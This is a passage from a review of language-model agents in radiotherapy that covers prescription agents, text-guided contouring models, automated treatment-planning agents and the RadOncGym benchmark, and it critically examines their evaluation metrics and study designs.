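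- The dosimetrist agent turns these into a planning strategy, writes scripts that run the optimisation, and checks the resulting DVH against the limits.
- The medical physicist agent checks the dose figures, the technical feasibility and the imaging needed to position the patient.
- The coordinator checks that the data are complete and runs the other agents in order.

The oncologist agent must reach agreement with the dosimetrist agent at one checkpoint and with the physicist agent at another. The abstract doesn't mention a human clinician at either. The system stops if the staging is incomplete or data on earlier radiotherapy are unavailable. This is a sensible safeguard because earlier treatment is easily overlooked in a patient's record, but the abstract doesn't report how well it worked.

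The team ran the system on 11 prostate cases from an open database. The cases covered low, intermediate and high risk, with Gleason scores (pathologists' grades of how aggressive the cancer looks) from 6 to 8. The prescriptions were 78 Gy for seven patients, 70 Gy for one and 60 Gy for three. According to the abstract, the plans met the prescription for the high-dose target in every case. In the 78 Gy plans, 98% of that target received at least 76.9 Gy on average.

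The plans did worse at sparing organs. The rectal limit allowed at most 5% of the rectum to receive 75 Gy, but the average was 7.0%, and 64% of cases exceeded the limit. That percentage matches seven of the 11 cases, and seven plans prescribed 78 Gy. A 60 Gy plan could reach 75 Gy only where the dose was 125% of its prescription, so very likely all the 78 Gy plans exceeded the rectal limit and no others did. Fewer than 15% of cases violated bladder limits. According to the abstract, 55% of the dose-escalated plans also exceeded the high-dose thresholds for the small bowel, although no whole number of plans out of seven rounds to 55%.

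Zhang and colleagues conclude that dose escalation was associated with a larger rectal volume receiving more than 75 Gy. Much of that association comes from the choice of threshold, because a plan that prescribes 60 Gy will hardly ever deliver 75 Gy anywhere. If the three 60 Gy plans used 20 fractions, a comparable threshold for them would be about 61 Gy (with α/β = 3 Gy). Readers can't make this correction from the abstract, which gives total doses but not the number of fractions.

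An oncologist who saw 7% where the limit was 5% could accept it, ask for another optimisation or choose a different schedule. The checkpoints exist for this kind of exchange, but the abstract doesn't explain how the plans passed them or whether the oncologist agent ever reconsidered a dose.

More importantly, the team reports no comparison with physicians' prescriptions. Target coverage measures only whether the optimiser delivered what the agent prescribed, so it would have looked just as good if the agent had prescribed 78 Gy for a man who needed no treatment. The study therefore shows that language models can turn a prescription into a planning script, but gives almost no evidence that the prescriptions were right. The abstract also does not describe an agent drawing the target.

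### Comparing recommendations with those of specialists

Ding and colleagues further trained two small open models to recommend treatments, using 7,903 cases from one institution's database, each with a diagnosis and the treatment given. Clinicians judged more than 60% of the proposed regimens acceptable. The trained LLaMA-2 model chose the recorded type of radiation, such as photons or protons, in 70.5% of cases, compared with 49.9% before the extra training. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and a current model might do considerably better.

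The same test included ROUGE-1, an automatic score that counts the words shared by the model's answer and the recorded one. It rose from 0.075 to 0.531 with training. ROUGE-1 is a poor measure for prescriptions because "60 Gy in 20 fractions" and "60 Gy in 30 fractions" differ by only one word, but the first gives 3 Gy a session and the second gives 2 Gy.

Guo and colleagues cite a kidney cancer study with a similar level of agreement, in which AI suggestions matched the decisions of a specialist meeting in 62.1% of cases. Those decisions covered treatment in general, and radiotherapy is only a small part of kidney cancer care.

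Some steps before a recommendation have a correct answer. Prostate risk groups follow published cut-offs for PSA, Gleason score and tumour stage, and ordinary code can apply them exactly. UroToday's *A Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Multi-Agent Framework for Risk Stratification* (2025) describes a team that had already combined language models with a rule-based algorithm to assign risk groups. Choosing a treatment within a risk group takes more judgement, which fixed rules can't replace.

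### How a model combines text with a CT scan

Most work on treatment targets uses a single trained network. Oh and colleagues built an influential early one, LLMSeg, for breast cancer and later extended it to prostate cancer. It takes the planning CT and a short clinical text that gives the side of the tumour, the type of surgery and the stage. In a stage such as T2N1M0, T describes the tumour's size or extent, N whether it has reached lymph nodes, and M whether it has spread to distant organs.

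The seven-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2 converts the text into a few vectors, or lists of numbers. The team left the model's weights unchanged and trained only extra input vectors that steer it towards this task. An image network converts the CT into feature maps at several resolutions, from fine edges to coarse anatomy.

The two streams meet in a step called cross-attention. In simplified form, the network updates the image features f at location i by

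$$f_i' = f_i + \sum_n a_{in} v_n, \qquad a_{in} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_r \exp(q_i \cdot k_r/\sqrt{m})}$$

Here q_i is a vector calculated from the image at that location, k_n and v_n are calculated from text vector n, and m is the length of q_i. The weight a_in is large where image and text match, so a location above the collarbone can receive a different update when the text contains N1 instead of N0. LLMSeg updates the text vectors from the image in the same way. A final network then estimates the probability that each voxel belongs to the target.

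To test whether the text affected the target, Oh and colleagues changed it while keeping the scan the same. The model added the regional nodes when they raised the N stage, and drew the other breast when they switched the side. When they changed breast-conserving surgery to mastectomy, the target grew to include the skin and chest wall.

The researchers also removed input items one at a time. When the N stage was missing for an early cancer that needed no node treatment, the model still included some of the nodes. When the side was missing, it contoured the wrong breast. The model returns a contour even when an entry is missing.

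### The Dice score

Researchers usually grade such contours with the Dice score, which measures how far two volumes overlap. If A is the model's contour and B the reference contour,

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The score is 1 for identical contours and 0 for contours that don't overlap. Suppose the reference contains 100 voxels, the model draws 90, and the two share 80. The score is 2 × 80 / (90 + 100), or about 0.84.

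The score counts every voxel equally, so a small region barely affects it. For example, a breast target of 880 cubic centimetres might include 800 of breast and 80 of lymph node regions. One model might draw the breast perfectly but miss the nodes, while another includes the nodes but draws rough edges everywhere.

| Contour | Volume drawn | Volume shared with reference | Dice | Node region covered |
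|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast only, perfect edges | 800 cm³ | 800 cm³ | 0.95 | 0% |
| Breast and nodes, rough edges | 900 cm³ | 780 cm³ | 0.88 | 90% |

The first contour scores higher, but it would leave possible cancer in the nodes untreated. An oncologist could smooth the second contour's edges in a few minutes.

Oh and colleagues show such a miss in a patient whose reference target included the breast and nodes, where a model that used only the CT contoured the breast alone. This model's average Dice was still only 0.02 below LLMSeg's at the hospital where they trained both. The gap was much wider when an oncologist scored the contours on criteria such as whether they covered the correct side and regions.

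Kombat, Grimbergen and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Context*, reviewed 13 studies of target-drawing models that take text, clicks or other prompts. They recommend reporting sensitivity, the share of the reference that the model covers, and precision, the share of the model's contour that lies inside the reference. None of the 13 studies did so. These figures can still mislead if researchers calculate them for the whole target. The breast-only contour above has a sensitivity of 91% and a precision of 100%, but scoring the nodes separately shows that the contour omits them. Twelve of the studies reported a boundary measure, the distance within which 95% of the compared boundary points lie, and this would probably reveal the omission too.

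### Results at the home hospital and elsewhere

Several text-guided models followed LLMSeg. RO-LMM, from an overlapping team, has a language model summarise clinical reports into a treatment strategy before the image network draws the breast target. MedFormer and RadFormer use GPT-4 to extract tumour details from patient records. TG-SegNet, for rectal cancer, combines the stage and a list of the regions to treat with points marked on the scan. Kombat and colleagues give these Dice scores:

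| Model | Target | Test patients | With text | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSeg | Breast CTV | 307, home hospital | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| LLMSeg | Breast CTV | 206, outside hospital | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| LLMSeg | Breast CTV | 204, outside hospital, different scanner | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| RO-LMM (2025) | Breast CTV | 593, internal | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| RO-LMM (2025) | Breast CTV | 81, external | 0.76 | 0.69 |
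| MedFormer (2025) | Prostate GTV | 20 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| RadFormer (2025) | Head and neck GTV | 598 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| TG-SegNet (2026) | Rectal CTV | 115 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Text improved the score in every row, and in the breast studies it helped most at outside hospitals. Oh and colleagues plausibly explain that a different scanner changes how a CT looks but not what "left breast, N1" means. However, their two outside hospitals belong to the same university health system as the first, so the doctors there may share contouring habits. The image-only score of 0.44 is also easy to beat, because that network failed outright on the unfamiliar scans. Even with text, RO-LMM's score fell by 0.08 outside its home cohort.

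*Intelligent Support for Radiotherapy* reports that the boundary distance also fell for MedFormer, from 19.1 to 9.9 millimetres. Because the test included only 20 patients, the results justify little beyond a larger trial of the idea.

TG-SegNet's high score calls for caution for a different reason. Its prompt lists the regions to treat, which is the main clinical decision, so the network only has to find those regions on the scan. In a cervical cancer study that Kombat and colleagues describe, the text came from published guidelines instead of patient records. The score for the main target was 0.80 with the text and 0.79 without it, which was not a significant difference. This may be because the guideline wording was the same for every patient and so gave the network no information about how patients differ.

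No study in the review calculated how the contour errors would affect the dose. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a separate head and neck contouring challenge, geometric accuracy did not clearly correlate with whether plans met their dose limits.

### From text-guided networks to agents

LLMSeg and its successors are not agents, because they don't choose any steps. They also learn contouring rules from past cases, so a hospital that adopts a new guideline would probably have to retrain them. *A Guideline-Aware AI Agent for Zero-Shot Target Volume Auto-Delineation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents OncoAgent as a way to avoid this retraining. It converts the text of a guideline into a three-dimensional contour without training on expert-drawn examples.

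Omrani et al. and Buchner et al. propose broader systems, in which a language model would read the patient's record, look up the guideline for that cancer, and call separate tools to outline the tumour, find suspicious nodes and add margins. It would then compare the result with the guideline and mark doubtful areas for the oncologist. Both teams describe this as future work, and Buchner et al. add that nobody has yet shown a model outlining specific lymph node levels based on a guideline's wording.

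One obstacle is that a drawing tool may ignore part of its instructions. VoxTell, a general model that outlines whatever a written phrase describes, is an obvious candidate. In experiments on lung tumours that Buchner and colleagues cite, its contours depended mainly on the location in the text and hardly at all on tumour type or stage. This is harmless for a visible tumour, but for a CTV the agent could read "N2" correctly, pass it on, and get back a target without the nodes. In their own tests on brain metastases, Buchner and colleagues also found that VoxTell outlined the tumours well but did not follow an instruction to add a margin.

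Kombat and colleagues note that the few studies of wrong or missing text found drops in accuracy ranging from severe to almost none. A model that is unaffected by wrong text may also be making little use of correct text. When researchers trained a version of VoxTell to follow corrections on brain tumours, correct instructions improved its Dice score by only 0.02 to 0.05 over blank or contradictory ones. Testing a model with deliberately altered text, as Oh and colleagues did, is therefore more informative than reporting another average score.

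### When specialists disagree

All these scores use one doctor's contour as the ground truth. Kombat and colleagues cite evidence that differences between oncologists' target contours cause more geometric uncertainty than patient positioning or organ motion. *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026) reports larger boundary errors on targets than on organs and attributes the gap partly to this disagreement.

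Small differences between experts' outlines limit the Dice score a model is likely to reach. Suppose two oncologists outline the same round tumour, one with a radius of 20 millimetres and the other with 23. The Dice score between their outlines is 2 × 20³ / (20³ + 23³), or 0.79. If the radii were 60 and 63 millimetres, the same 3-millimetre difference would give 0.93. So a model that scores 0.80 on a small tumour may be as close to the reference as a second oncologist, and scores for targets of different sizes are not comparable. In one throat cancer study in Kombat and colleagues' review, a model scored only 0.80, yet oncologists generally preferred its outlines to manual ones.

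Buchner and colleagues report that oncologists who follow a guideline disagree substantially less, but guidelines also differ from each other. Oh and colleagues used an American guideline for the nodes above the collarbone in patients with more extensive node involvement, and a European one in other patients. A hospital that used only one of these guidelines would mark some of LLMSeg's targets as wrong.

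Recommendations on treatment and dose have the same problem. Ding and colleagues note that several regimens can be reasonable for one diagnosis, depending on local practice and the patient's other illnesses. The 62.1% agreement in kidney cancer is hard to interpret without knowing how often a second specialist meeting would have agreed with the first. The AI would be doing almost as well as a second meeting if the two meetings agreed 65% of the time, but much worse if they agreed 95% of the time.

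Buchner and colleagues describe a contouring network that shows its uncertainty by drawing 95% confidence bands around the target after prostate surgery, when no visible tumour marks the edge. The bands show the oncologist where to look most carefully. Zhang and colleagues' agent gave each patient a single prescription, but a prescribing agent could also show uncertainty by listing each schedule that the guidelines allow, with the assumption, such as the value of α/β, that would favour one over another.

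## How agents adjust the dose inside the planning system

Most planning agents start from approved contours and a written prescription, and look for objectives and weights that make the TPS produce an acceptable dose. The fullest account comes from Maniscalco and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, who connected seven agents to a commercial TPS and ran them on 60 past cases.

### One iteration, step by step

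A person starts each session by selecting the patient and an existing clinical plan. The platform copies that plan's beams and prescription into a new plan with no dose or objectives. The first agent then looks up the dose goals, using the physician's directive for the patient if one exists. If not, it uses the hospital's limits for that disease site and fractionation, or general safety limits if those don't exist either. It also retrieves notes on similar cases, which the system wrote earlier while planning 20 other patients and comparing its choices with their clinical plans.

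Next, a neural network trained on 700 patients predicts a three-dimensional dose from the scan, the contours, the prescription and the dose limits. The prediction only has to show roughly what the patient's anatomy allows. The agents use it to set their first objectives, which earlier systems took from past plans, templates or a person.

The platform then runs the same cycle five times. Suppose a prostate patient's plan has reached the second cycle (the numbers are invented). At least 95% of the PTV must receive the prescribed 60 Gy, and no more than 20% of the rectum may receive 50 Gy or more. The current plan covers 96.5% of the PTV but gives at least 50 Gy to 24% of the rectum, compared with the 18% the network predicted.

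1. The DVH analysis agent compares the current doses with the goals, the prediction and the previous cycle. It reports that the rectum exceeds its limit and that the prediction suggests room for improvement.
2. The image analysis agent receives CT slices with the dose drawn over them and describes where the dose falls. Here the 50 Gy region bulges backwards into the rectum.
3. The planning agent combines the two reports and proposes changes to the objectives.
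4. The critic agent approves the proposal, approves it with warnings, or rejects it and returns it to the planning agent with reasons.
5. The tool execution agent checks each command against its stated reason and sends it to the TPS.
6. The TPS optimises the plan again and recalculates the dose, and the next cycle starts from the result.

The planning agent has to state the effect it expects, and the risks, before it lists any command. For the rectum, its proposal might contain:

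| Part of the proposal | Content |
|---|---|
| Expected effect | The share of the rectum receiving 50 Gy falls from 24% to about 20% |
| Warning | Target coverage may fall from 96.5% towards 95%, mainly at the edge next to the rectum |
| Command | Lower the rectum's 50 Gy objective from 20% to 16% of its volume and raise the weight from 60 to 80 |

The new objective is deliberately stricter than the clinical limit. An objective stops influencing the dose once the plan meets it, so planners usually aim below the dose they want. *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a hidden rule that a language model won't follow unless its instructions include it. If the recalculated plan gives 50 Gy to 19.5% of the rectum and covers 95.2% of the PTV, it meets both goals, though coverage has fallen by 1.3 percentage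 points.

In the test, the agents changed an average of 11.9 objectives per cycle from the second cycle onwards. The average change to an objective's dose shrank from 2.17 Gy in the second cycle to 1.30 Gy in the fifth, which fits a pattern of coarse adjustment followed by fine tuning. With so many changes per cycle, it is hard to know which one produced a given effect, even for the planning agent when it reviews its own history for strategies that failed.

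### Tool permissions and the critic

Only the tool execution agent can send commands to the TPS. The agent that looks up goals can read the plan and the hospital's notes but can't change either. The DVH, image, planning and critic agents have no tools, so they can only receive data and return text. A seventh agent can write new notes, but the team switched it off during the test so that one test case could not influence the next. Ordinary code controls which agent runs when.

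These permissions keep some mistakes out of the plan. If the image agent misreads a slice, its error has to get past three other agents first. Wang and Liu (2025) list inaccurate reading of dose images as a limitation of their system, GPT-Plan, in *A feasibility study of automating radiotherapy planning with large language model agents*.

Permissions control who can issue a command, but they don't ensure that the command is a good one. The tool execution agent checks whether a command fits its stated reason, so a mistaken command with a plausible reason will pass. All seven agents also run on the same model, GPT-5.2, which might make the same error at several stages.

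The critic is meant to catch bad proposals. It rejects any objective that would force a minimum dose into a healthy organ, and any command that removes the objectives protecting target coverage. It only warns about lesser problems, such as unbalanced weights or values outside the usual range, and those warnings carry over to later cycles. Ordinary code could enforce the prohibitions more reliably than a language model, which is more useful for questions that need context, such as whether a trade-off suits a particular patient. Maniscalco and colleagues report no run without the critic, so their results don't show how much it helped.

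### Results on 60 past cases

The test covered 20 brain, 20 lung and 20 prostate cases, half planned with IMRT and half with VMAT, with prescriptions from 20 Gy to 79.2 Gy. The team scored each plan by the share of dose criteria it met. On average, the agents' plans met 89.8% and the clinical reference plans met 85.2%. The agents did better in 35 cases, equally well in 13 and worse in 12. On a plan with 20 criteria, a difference of 4.6 percentage points is slightly less than one criterion.

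Splitting the cases by technique changes the picture:

| Technique | Cases | Reference plans | Agents' plans | Better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMRT | 30 | 84.3% | 94.1% | 25 / 5 / 0 |
| VMAT | 30 | 86.1% | 85.6% | 10 / 8 / 12 |

All of the average gain came from IMRT. For VMAT the difference was not significant (p = 0.770). Maniscalco and colleagues suggest that the TPS's scripting interface is partly responsible. A VMAT optimisation runs in stages, and the metal leaves move a lot in the early stages but only slightly in the later ones. The agents could change objectives before an optimisation started but not between its stages, so the main shapes were already set by the time they saw a result. IMRT avoids this problem because the system works out the leaf positions after it has set the intensities. If this explanation is right, a better interface might help more than a better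 language model.

The improvements also varied by organ. In prostate cases the highest dose to the femoral heads fell by 5.3% of the prescription and the mean dose to the penile bulb by 4.0%. The dose to the rectum, which often limits prostate treatment, hardly changed. The share of the rectum receiving half the prescription fell by 0.7 percentage points, with wide variation between patients. The team scaled each plan to match the reference plan's target coverage, but the dose reaching 95% of the target was still lower by an average of 0.86% of the prescription, or about 0.5 Gy for a 60 Gy prescription. A lower target dose makes organs easier to spare, but this difference is too small to explain the IMRT gain.

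### Choosing the best of five

The 89.8% is the average score of the best plan from each run, whichever of the five cycles produced it. The averages for single cycles are much closer to the reference:

| Plans scored | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|
| Agents, first cycle | 84.0% |
| Clinical reference | 85.2% |
| Agents, fifth cycle | 86.0% |
| Agents, best of five | 89.8% |

A hospital's plans would have scored 0.8 points higher than those of its own planners if it had always used the fifth plan, and 1.2 points lower if it had stopped after the first.

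There are good reasons to choose the best of the five plans. Human planners don't submit their last attempt if an earlier one was better, and the reference plan was probably the best of several tries. The criteria are known before treatment, so a hospital could also run five cycles for a new patient and keep the highest-scoring plan. More than half of the cases peaked by the second cycle, so always keeping the fifth plan would make little sense. The selected plans do meet 89.8% of the criteria.

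The case against concerns what else the number seems to show. Maniscalco and colleagues suggest that repeated self-correction may be a key mechanism of their system, but the average rose by only 2 points between the first cycle and the fifth. Taking the best of several varying scores raises the result even when nothing is improving. If five scores vary independently around the same average μ with standard deviation σ, and follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is

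$$\mathrm{E}[\max] \approx \mu + 1.16\,\sigma$$

With μ at about 85%, a σ of about 4 points would be enough to reach 89.8%. On a plan with 20 criteria, that is a change of less than one criterion from cycle to cycle. This is only a rough check, because the five scores in a run aren't independent, but selection alone could account for most of the gap between a typical cycle's score and the headline score. A control that changed objectives at random and also kept the best of five would have helped to separate the effect of selection from the effect of the agent's choices.

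The comparison also favours the agents because the same score is used to select their plan and to evaluate it. The human planner was seeking the physician's approval, which depends on more than the listed criteria. A fairer test would select plans by this score and then have physicians compare them without knowing who made them.

The IMRT plans beat their reference average at every disease site from the first cycle, before any selection, but the VMAT plans initially fell short of theirs. IMRT exceeded 84.3% in the first cycle and the two halves together averaged 84.0%, so VMAT must have averaged less than 83.7%, at least 2.4 points below its reference. The finding of no significant difference in VMAT therefore depends on choosing the best of five.

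### Copied beams and the 101-minute run

Each agent plan used the beam arrangement from the reference plan, which was five to nine fixed angles for IMRT and one to five arcs for VMAT. This makes the comparison cleaner, because any difference comes from the objectives, but it also means a human had already solved part of the problem. Beam angles determine which organs the radiation passes through, and a poor choice can make a limit impossible to meet whatever the weights. Maniscalco and colleagues describe the system as end-to-end, but for a new patient someone would first have to pick the beams or supply a template.

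The time comparison needs more caution. A run took 101 minutes on average, which the team compares with a mean of 66.5 hours for 14,756 plans made at the hospital between 2021 and 2025. The 66.5 hours are elapsed time, which includes queues and other work as well as planning. The 101 minutes are uninterrupted computing time after someone has selected the patient and the beams, and exclude any changes a physician might request afterwards.

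The language model's work took about 26 of the 101 minutes and cost $2.16 per case. The treatment planning system took most of the rest, and a human planner would also have to wait for it. The study did not measure hours of staff attention per approved plan with and without the agent, which would be the useful comparison.

### Other planning agents

A language model has no built-in knowledge of how a given weight will change a dose. The other planning agents differ mainly in how they get this knowledge. Yang and colleagues call their agent zero-shot because it is given no earlier plans. It relies on written explanations of how the optimiser behaves. GPT-Plan retrieves a hospital's past plans. *Automated radiotherapy treatment planning guided by GPT-4Vision* (Liu, Pastor-Serrano and colleagues, 2024) describes GPT-RadPlan, an agent built at Stanford that receives three approved plans with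 the settings that produced them.

Two systems use reinforcement learning. *A Machine-to-Machine Knowledge-Guided LLM Agent for Generalizable Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Abrar, Jia and Chi, 2026) uses a reinforcement-learning program to find parameter settings that work and pass them to a language model. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System* (Wang, Xiao and Chang, 2026) plans proton therapy, which uses charged particles that stop at a chosen depth in the body. In this system, a similar program makes five plans for each patient, and a language model then adjusts one of them on request.

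*Large Language Model Agents for Automated Radiotherapy Planning* describes DOLA, an agent that runs on a local model to protect patients' privacy and has ten iterations to improve each plan. SAGE, from the same group, keeps a human in the loop and plans radiosurgery, which delivers a single large dose to a small target.

| System | Patients and site | What the agent works from | Human role | Result |
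|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Plan | 12 lung, 5 cervical | Written criteria, past plans | Sets the criteria | Lung: better target coverage than an automated method, ECHO. Cervix: level with a senior physicist, better than a junior one |
| GPT-RadPlan | 17 prostate, 13 head and neck | DVH, dose images, three approved plans | Writes the requirements, can add comments | Organ doses 5 Gy lower on average than in clinical plans |
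| DOLA | 18 prostate | Clinical goals, retrieved text, feedback from earlier rounds | Sets the goals | A local model could optimise the plans, according to Maniscalco and colleagues |
| Zero-shot agent | 20 head and neck | DVH, penalty values, physician's limits, no past plans | Sets the limits | Similar organ sparing, lower maximum dose (106.5% of the prescription against 108.8%) |
| SAGE | 41 with brain metastases | Cases prescribed 18 Gy in one fraction | Takes part during planning | None given in Maniscalco and colleagues' survey |
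| Machine-to-machine agent | Prostate and liver, no number in the abstract | Settings found by reinforcement learning | None during planning | Fewer iterations than without those settings |
| Proton system | 21 head and neck; 8 test plans from 5 of them | Five automatic plans per patient, a written request | Writes the request, confirms each change | Often better trade-offs than the same model without special training |

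These results can't be ranked because the studies used different patients, criteria and comparisons. GPT-RadPlan's figure is especially hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues made the agent's plans in matRad, an open-source research system, while the clinical plans came from Eclipse, a commercial one. Some of the 5 Gy may therefore come from differences between the two systems. Their optimiser also forced 95% of the target to receive the prescribed dose, so poor weights from the language model could not reduce that coverage.

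The zero-shot study avoids this problem because Yang and colleagues ran both sets of plans in Eclipse. It also shows how an agent handles a limit it can't meet. In one patient, the highest dose to the jawbone had to stay below 70 Gy. The agent lowered the objective step by step to 58 Gy, but the dose levelled off at around 70 Gy while the penalty kept growing. The agent concluded that further sparing could compromise the target, so it relaxed the objective. For the pharynx, the physician had written only "minimize", so the agent started with a median of 45 Gy and tightened it when the dose responded well. Planning took less than five minutes.

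The same study tested the agent without the explanations of the optimiser. The average median dose to the pharynx rose from 39.9 to 49.2 Gy. The highest dose to the spinal cord and its 5-millimetre margin rose from 44.5 to 48.9 Gy, above the 45 Gy allowed by the only set of limits the paper prints. So the agent's success depended heavily on planning knowledge that people had written into its instructions. Abrar and colleagues also report that unguided language models struggle to settle on a good plan.

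### Whether the proton test was independent

Wang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, on examples of physicians' requests and good responses to them. They chose up to three starting plans from each of the 21 patients and wrote one request for each plan, which gave 50 samples. They used 42 for training and 8 for testing.

If the training and test samples share patients, the test is too easy. All plans for one patient have the same anatomy, and the model bases its adjustments on that patient's other plans. Training data that included a different request for the same patient would already show which objective values work.

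The paper doesn't state whether the training and test sets share patients. The eight test plans come from five patients. One supplied three plans and had no samples left for training, but the other four supplied one or two each and could also have supplied training samples. Keeping the patients separate was possible, since the remaining 16 could provide up to 48 samples and training needed only 42. Wang and colleagues also mention "patients with bilateral cancer in the test set", which may mean they split the data by patient. Until they confirm this, the results are best treated as a demonstration.

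The most detailed example concerns a patient whose left optic nerve was receiving 54.6 Gy, just over the limit of 54 Gy. The physician asked for lower doses to this nerve and three other organs without losing target coverage. An earlier plan had used an objective of 26.46 Gy for the nerve but had covered the target badly. The trained model therefore moved only a fifth of the way towards it:

$$0.8 \times 54 + 0.2 \times 26.46 = 48.49 \text{ Gy}$$

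It also raised the objective's weight from 1.0 to 1.5. After these and several other changes, the nerve received 49.1 Gy. The share of the main target receiving the full dose fell from 94.2% to 93.6%, and its hottest point rose from 110.7% to 111.9% of the prescription. The untrained model misread the earlier plan's settings, barely reduced the nerve's dose, and lowered the share of the main target receiving the full dose to 85.2%. Neither model corrected the dose to the right optic nerve, which was not mentioned in the request and still received about 55 Gy.

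In another test, the models were asked to improve target coverage and spare at least one lens of the eye. The trained model spared both lenses but slightly reduced coverage. The untrained model improved coverage but increased the dose to both lenses and created a hot spot of 121%. Wang and colleagues judged such trade-offs themselves and did not compare either model with a human planner. They also left out robust optimisation, which makes a proton plan tolerate small errors in position and depth, although they call it critical for clinical use.

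### RadOncGym

*RadOncGym* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a public benchmark for comparing agents under equal conditions, built from 60 head and neck patients. Each patient has ten AI-predicted doses, which makes 600 planning problems. An optimiser looks for beam intensities that reproduce the predicted dose as closely as physically possible, and the agent sets 12 weights that determine which deviations matter most.

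Ten clinical criteria determine the main score, such as a mean dose of at most 26 Gy to each parotid gland. The score is the average violation:

$$J = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \max\big(s_c\,(m_c - b_c),\; 0\big)$$

C is the set of criteria that apply to the patient, m_c is the measured dose and b_c is the limit. The sign s_c is +1 for an upper limit and −1 for a required minimum, so J counts only violations. Suppose the right parotid receives 29 Gy, which is 3 Gy over the limit, and the dose reaching 99% of the main target is 65 Gy, which is 1.5 Gy below the required 66.5 Gy. If the plan meets the other eight criteria, J is 4.5/10, or 0.45 Gy.

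A full optimisation takes several minutes, so RadOncGym also provides a quick statistical estimate of how much a set of weights will improve J. In 81.6% of cases, this estimate correctly predicted whether the agent's proposal would improve the plan. The agent has 16 turns and can request three full optimisations. The benchmark then keeps the fully optimised plan with the lowest J. Like the UT Southwestern study, it selects plans using the same score it reports. But it also reports two measures of closeness to the expert's dose that are not used for selection, and the agent improved both.

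The other methods were standard search algorithms that received the same quick estimates. Sobol search spreads its trials evenly over the possible weights, and Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to choose the next trial. The table shows how much each method reduced J compared with leaving all 12 weights at 1.

| Method | Full optimisations | Reduction in J | Minutes per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
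| Sobol search | 3 | 0.084 Gy | 21.8 |
| Bayesian (SAAS-BO) | 3 | 0.228 Gy | 20.2 |
| Bayesian (LogEI), 61 quick estimates | 3 | 0.484 Gy | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol agent | 3 | 0.613 Gy | 27.5 |
| Bayesian (SAAS-BO) | 16 | 0.649 Gy | 122.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol agent | 16 | 0.690 Gy | 136.3 |

With three full optimisations, the agent clearly beat every other method. Sobol search followed by selection achieved little, so choosing the best of a few arbitrary trials does not explain the agent's result in this setting. However, Bayesian search did slightly better with 16 full optimisations than the agent did with three, so the agent mainly saves computing time.

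The agent also received more detailed feedback than the algorithms did. Miao and colleagues removed this advantage in a control run, and the agent still reduced J by 0.590 Gy. That suggests it was proposing better weights, perhaps because the model had already learned something about planning. But many of its changes were the same for most patients. It raised the weight of the main target in 96.2% of problems and lowered the brainstem's in 88.3%. A fixed template with those changes might achieve much of the gain with almost no computing time, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

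Miao and colleagues also tested a critic that reviewed each proposal before a full optimisation. The agent reduced J by 0.613 Gy with the critic and by 0.610 Gy without it. The confidence intervals for the difference included zero on all three measures, so the critic brought no clear benefit. When the model first wrote an assessment of the plan in a separate step, as GPT-RadPlan does, the reduction was smaller, at 0.533 Gy. These results weaken the case for adding agents to improve plan quality. They don't rule out a safety benefit from UT Southwestern's critic, because a RadOncGym agent can only choose weights between 0.25 and 4, so it can't delete an objective or force dose into an organ.

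The agent's plans met every criterion in 20.5% of the problems, compared with 15.0% for the expert reference and 13.0% with all weights set to 1. The largest remaining violation in the agent's plans averaged 6.65 Gy. The expert's 15.0% is only 9 of 60 patients, so a few cases either way would change the comparison. The plans also specify only beam intensities, not the machine settings needed to deliver them.

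### What plan-quality scores leave out

The share of criteria met and the average violation can both hide a dangerous plan. Take two invented plans that have the same ten criteria as RadOncGym:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Right parotid, mean (limit 26 Gy) | 33 Gy | 25 Gy |
| Left parotid, mean (limit 26 Gy) | 34 Gy | 25 Gy |
| Spinal cord, near-maximum (limit 45 Gy) | 44 Gy | 60 Gy |
| Other seven criteria | Met | Met |
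| Share of criteria met | 80% | 90% |
| Average violation J | 1.5 Gy | 1.5 Gy |

Plan A could leave the patient with a permanently dry mouth, while Plan B could cause paralysis. Yet Plan B meets a larger share of the criteria, and J is the same for both plans. A score could avoid this problem by treating certain limits as absolute. In the UT Southwestern study, the agents' plans met every spinal cord criterion, but readers need the results for each organ to know that.

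Both scores also ignore how far a dose falls below its limit. A plan that gives the parotid 25.9 Gy counts the same as one that gives it 15 Gy, although the gland would probably work better after 15 Gy. An agent that optimises such a score has an incentive to let doses rise to the limit, and RadOncGym's agent often lowered the weights for the brainstem and spinal cord.

Measures of the target's dose have other gaps. The conformity index that Yang and colleagues use divides the volume receiving the prescribed dose by the volume of the target. It compares only sizes, so a high-dose region as large as the target would score a perfect 1 even if it lay next to the tumour. In their experiment without explanations of the optimiser, the index for the high-dose target improved slightly, from 1.18 to 1.17, while the organ doses got much worse. Ding and colleagues describe a study by Wei and colleagues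 in which another agent beat manual plans for 35 cervical cancer patients on conformity and evenness of dose. Those gains alone are weak evidence that the agent's plans were better.

The experts' results are the clearest sign that the criteria are incomplete. In RadOncGym, the expert reference met 73.7% of the individual criteria, while plans with unadjusted weights met 77.9%. It's hard to believe that experienced planners do worse than default settings. Their plans may have scored lower partly because they had to work on a real machine, and the planners may also have been pursuing goals outside the ten criteria. Maniscalco and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their score, because physicians share some preferences in conversation and leave others unsaid.

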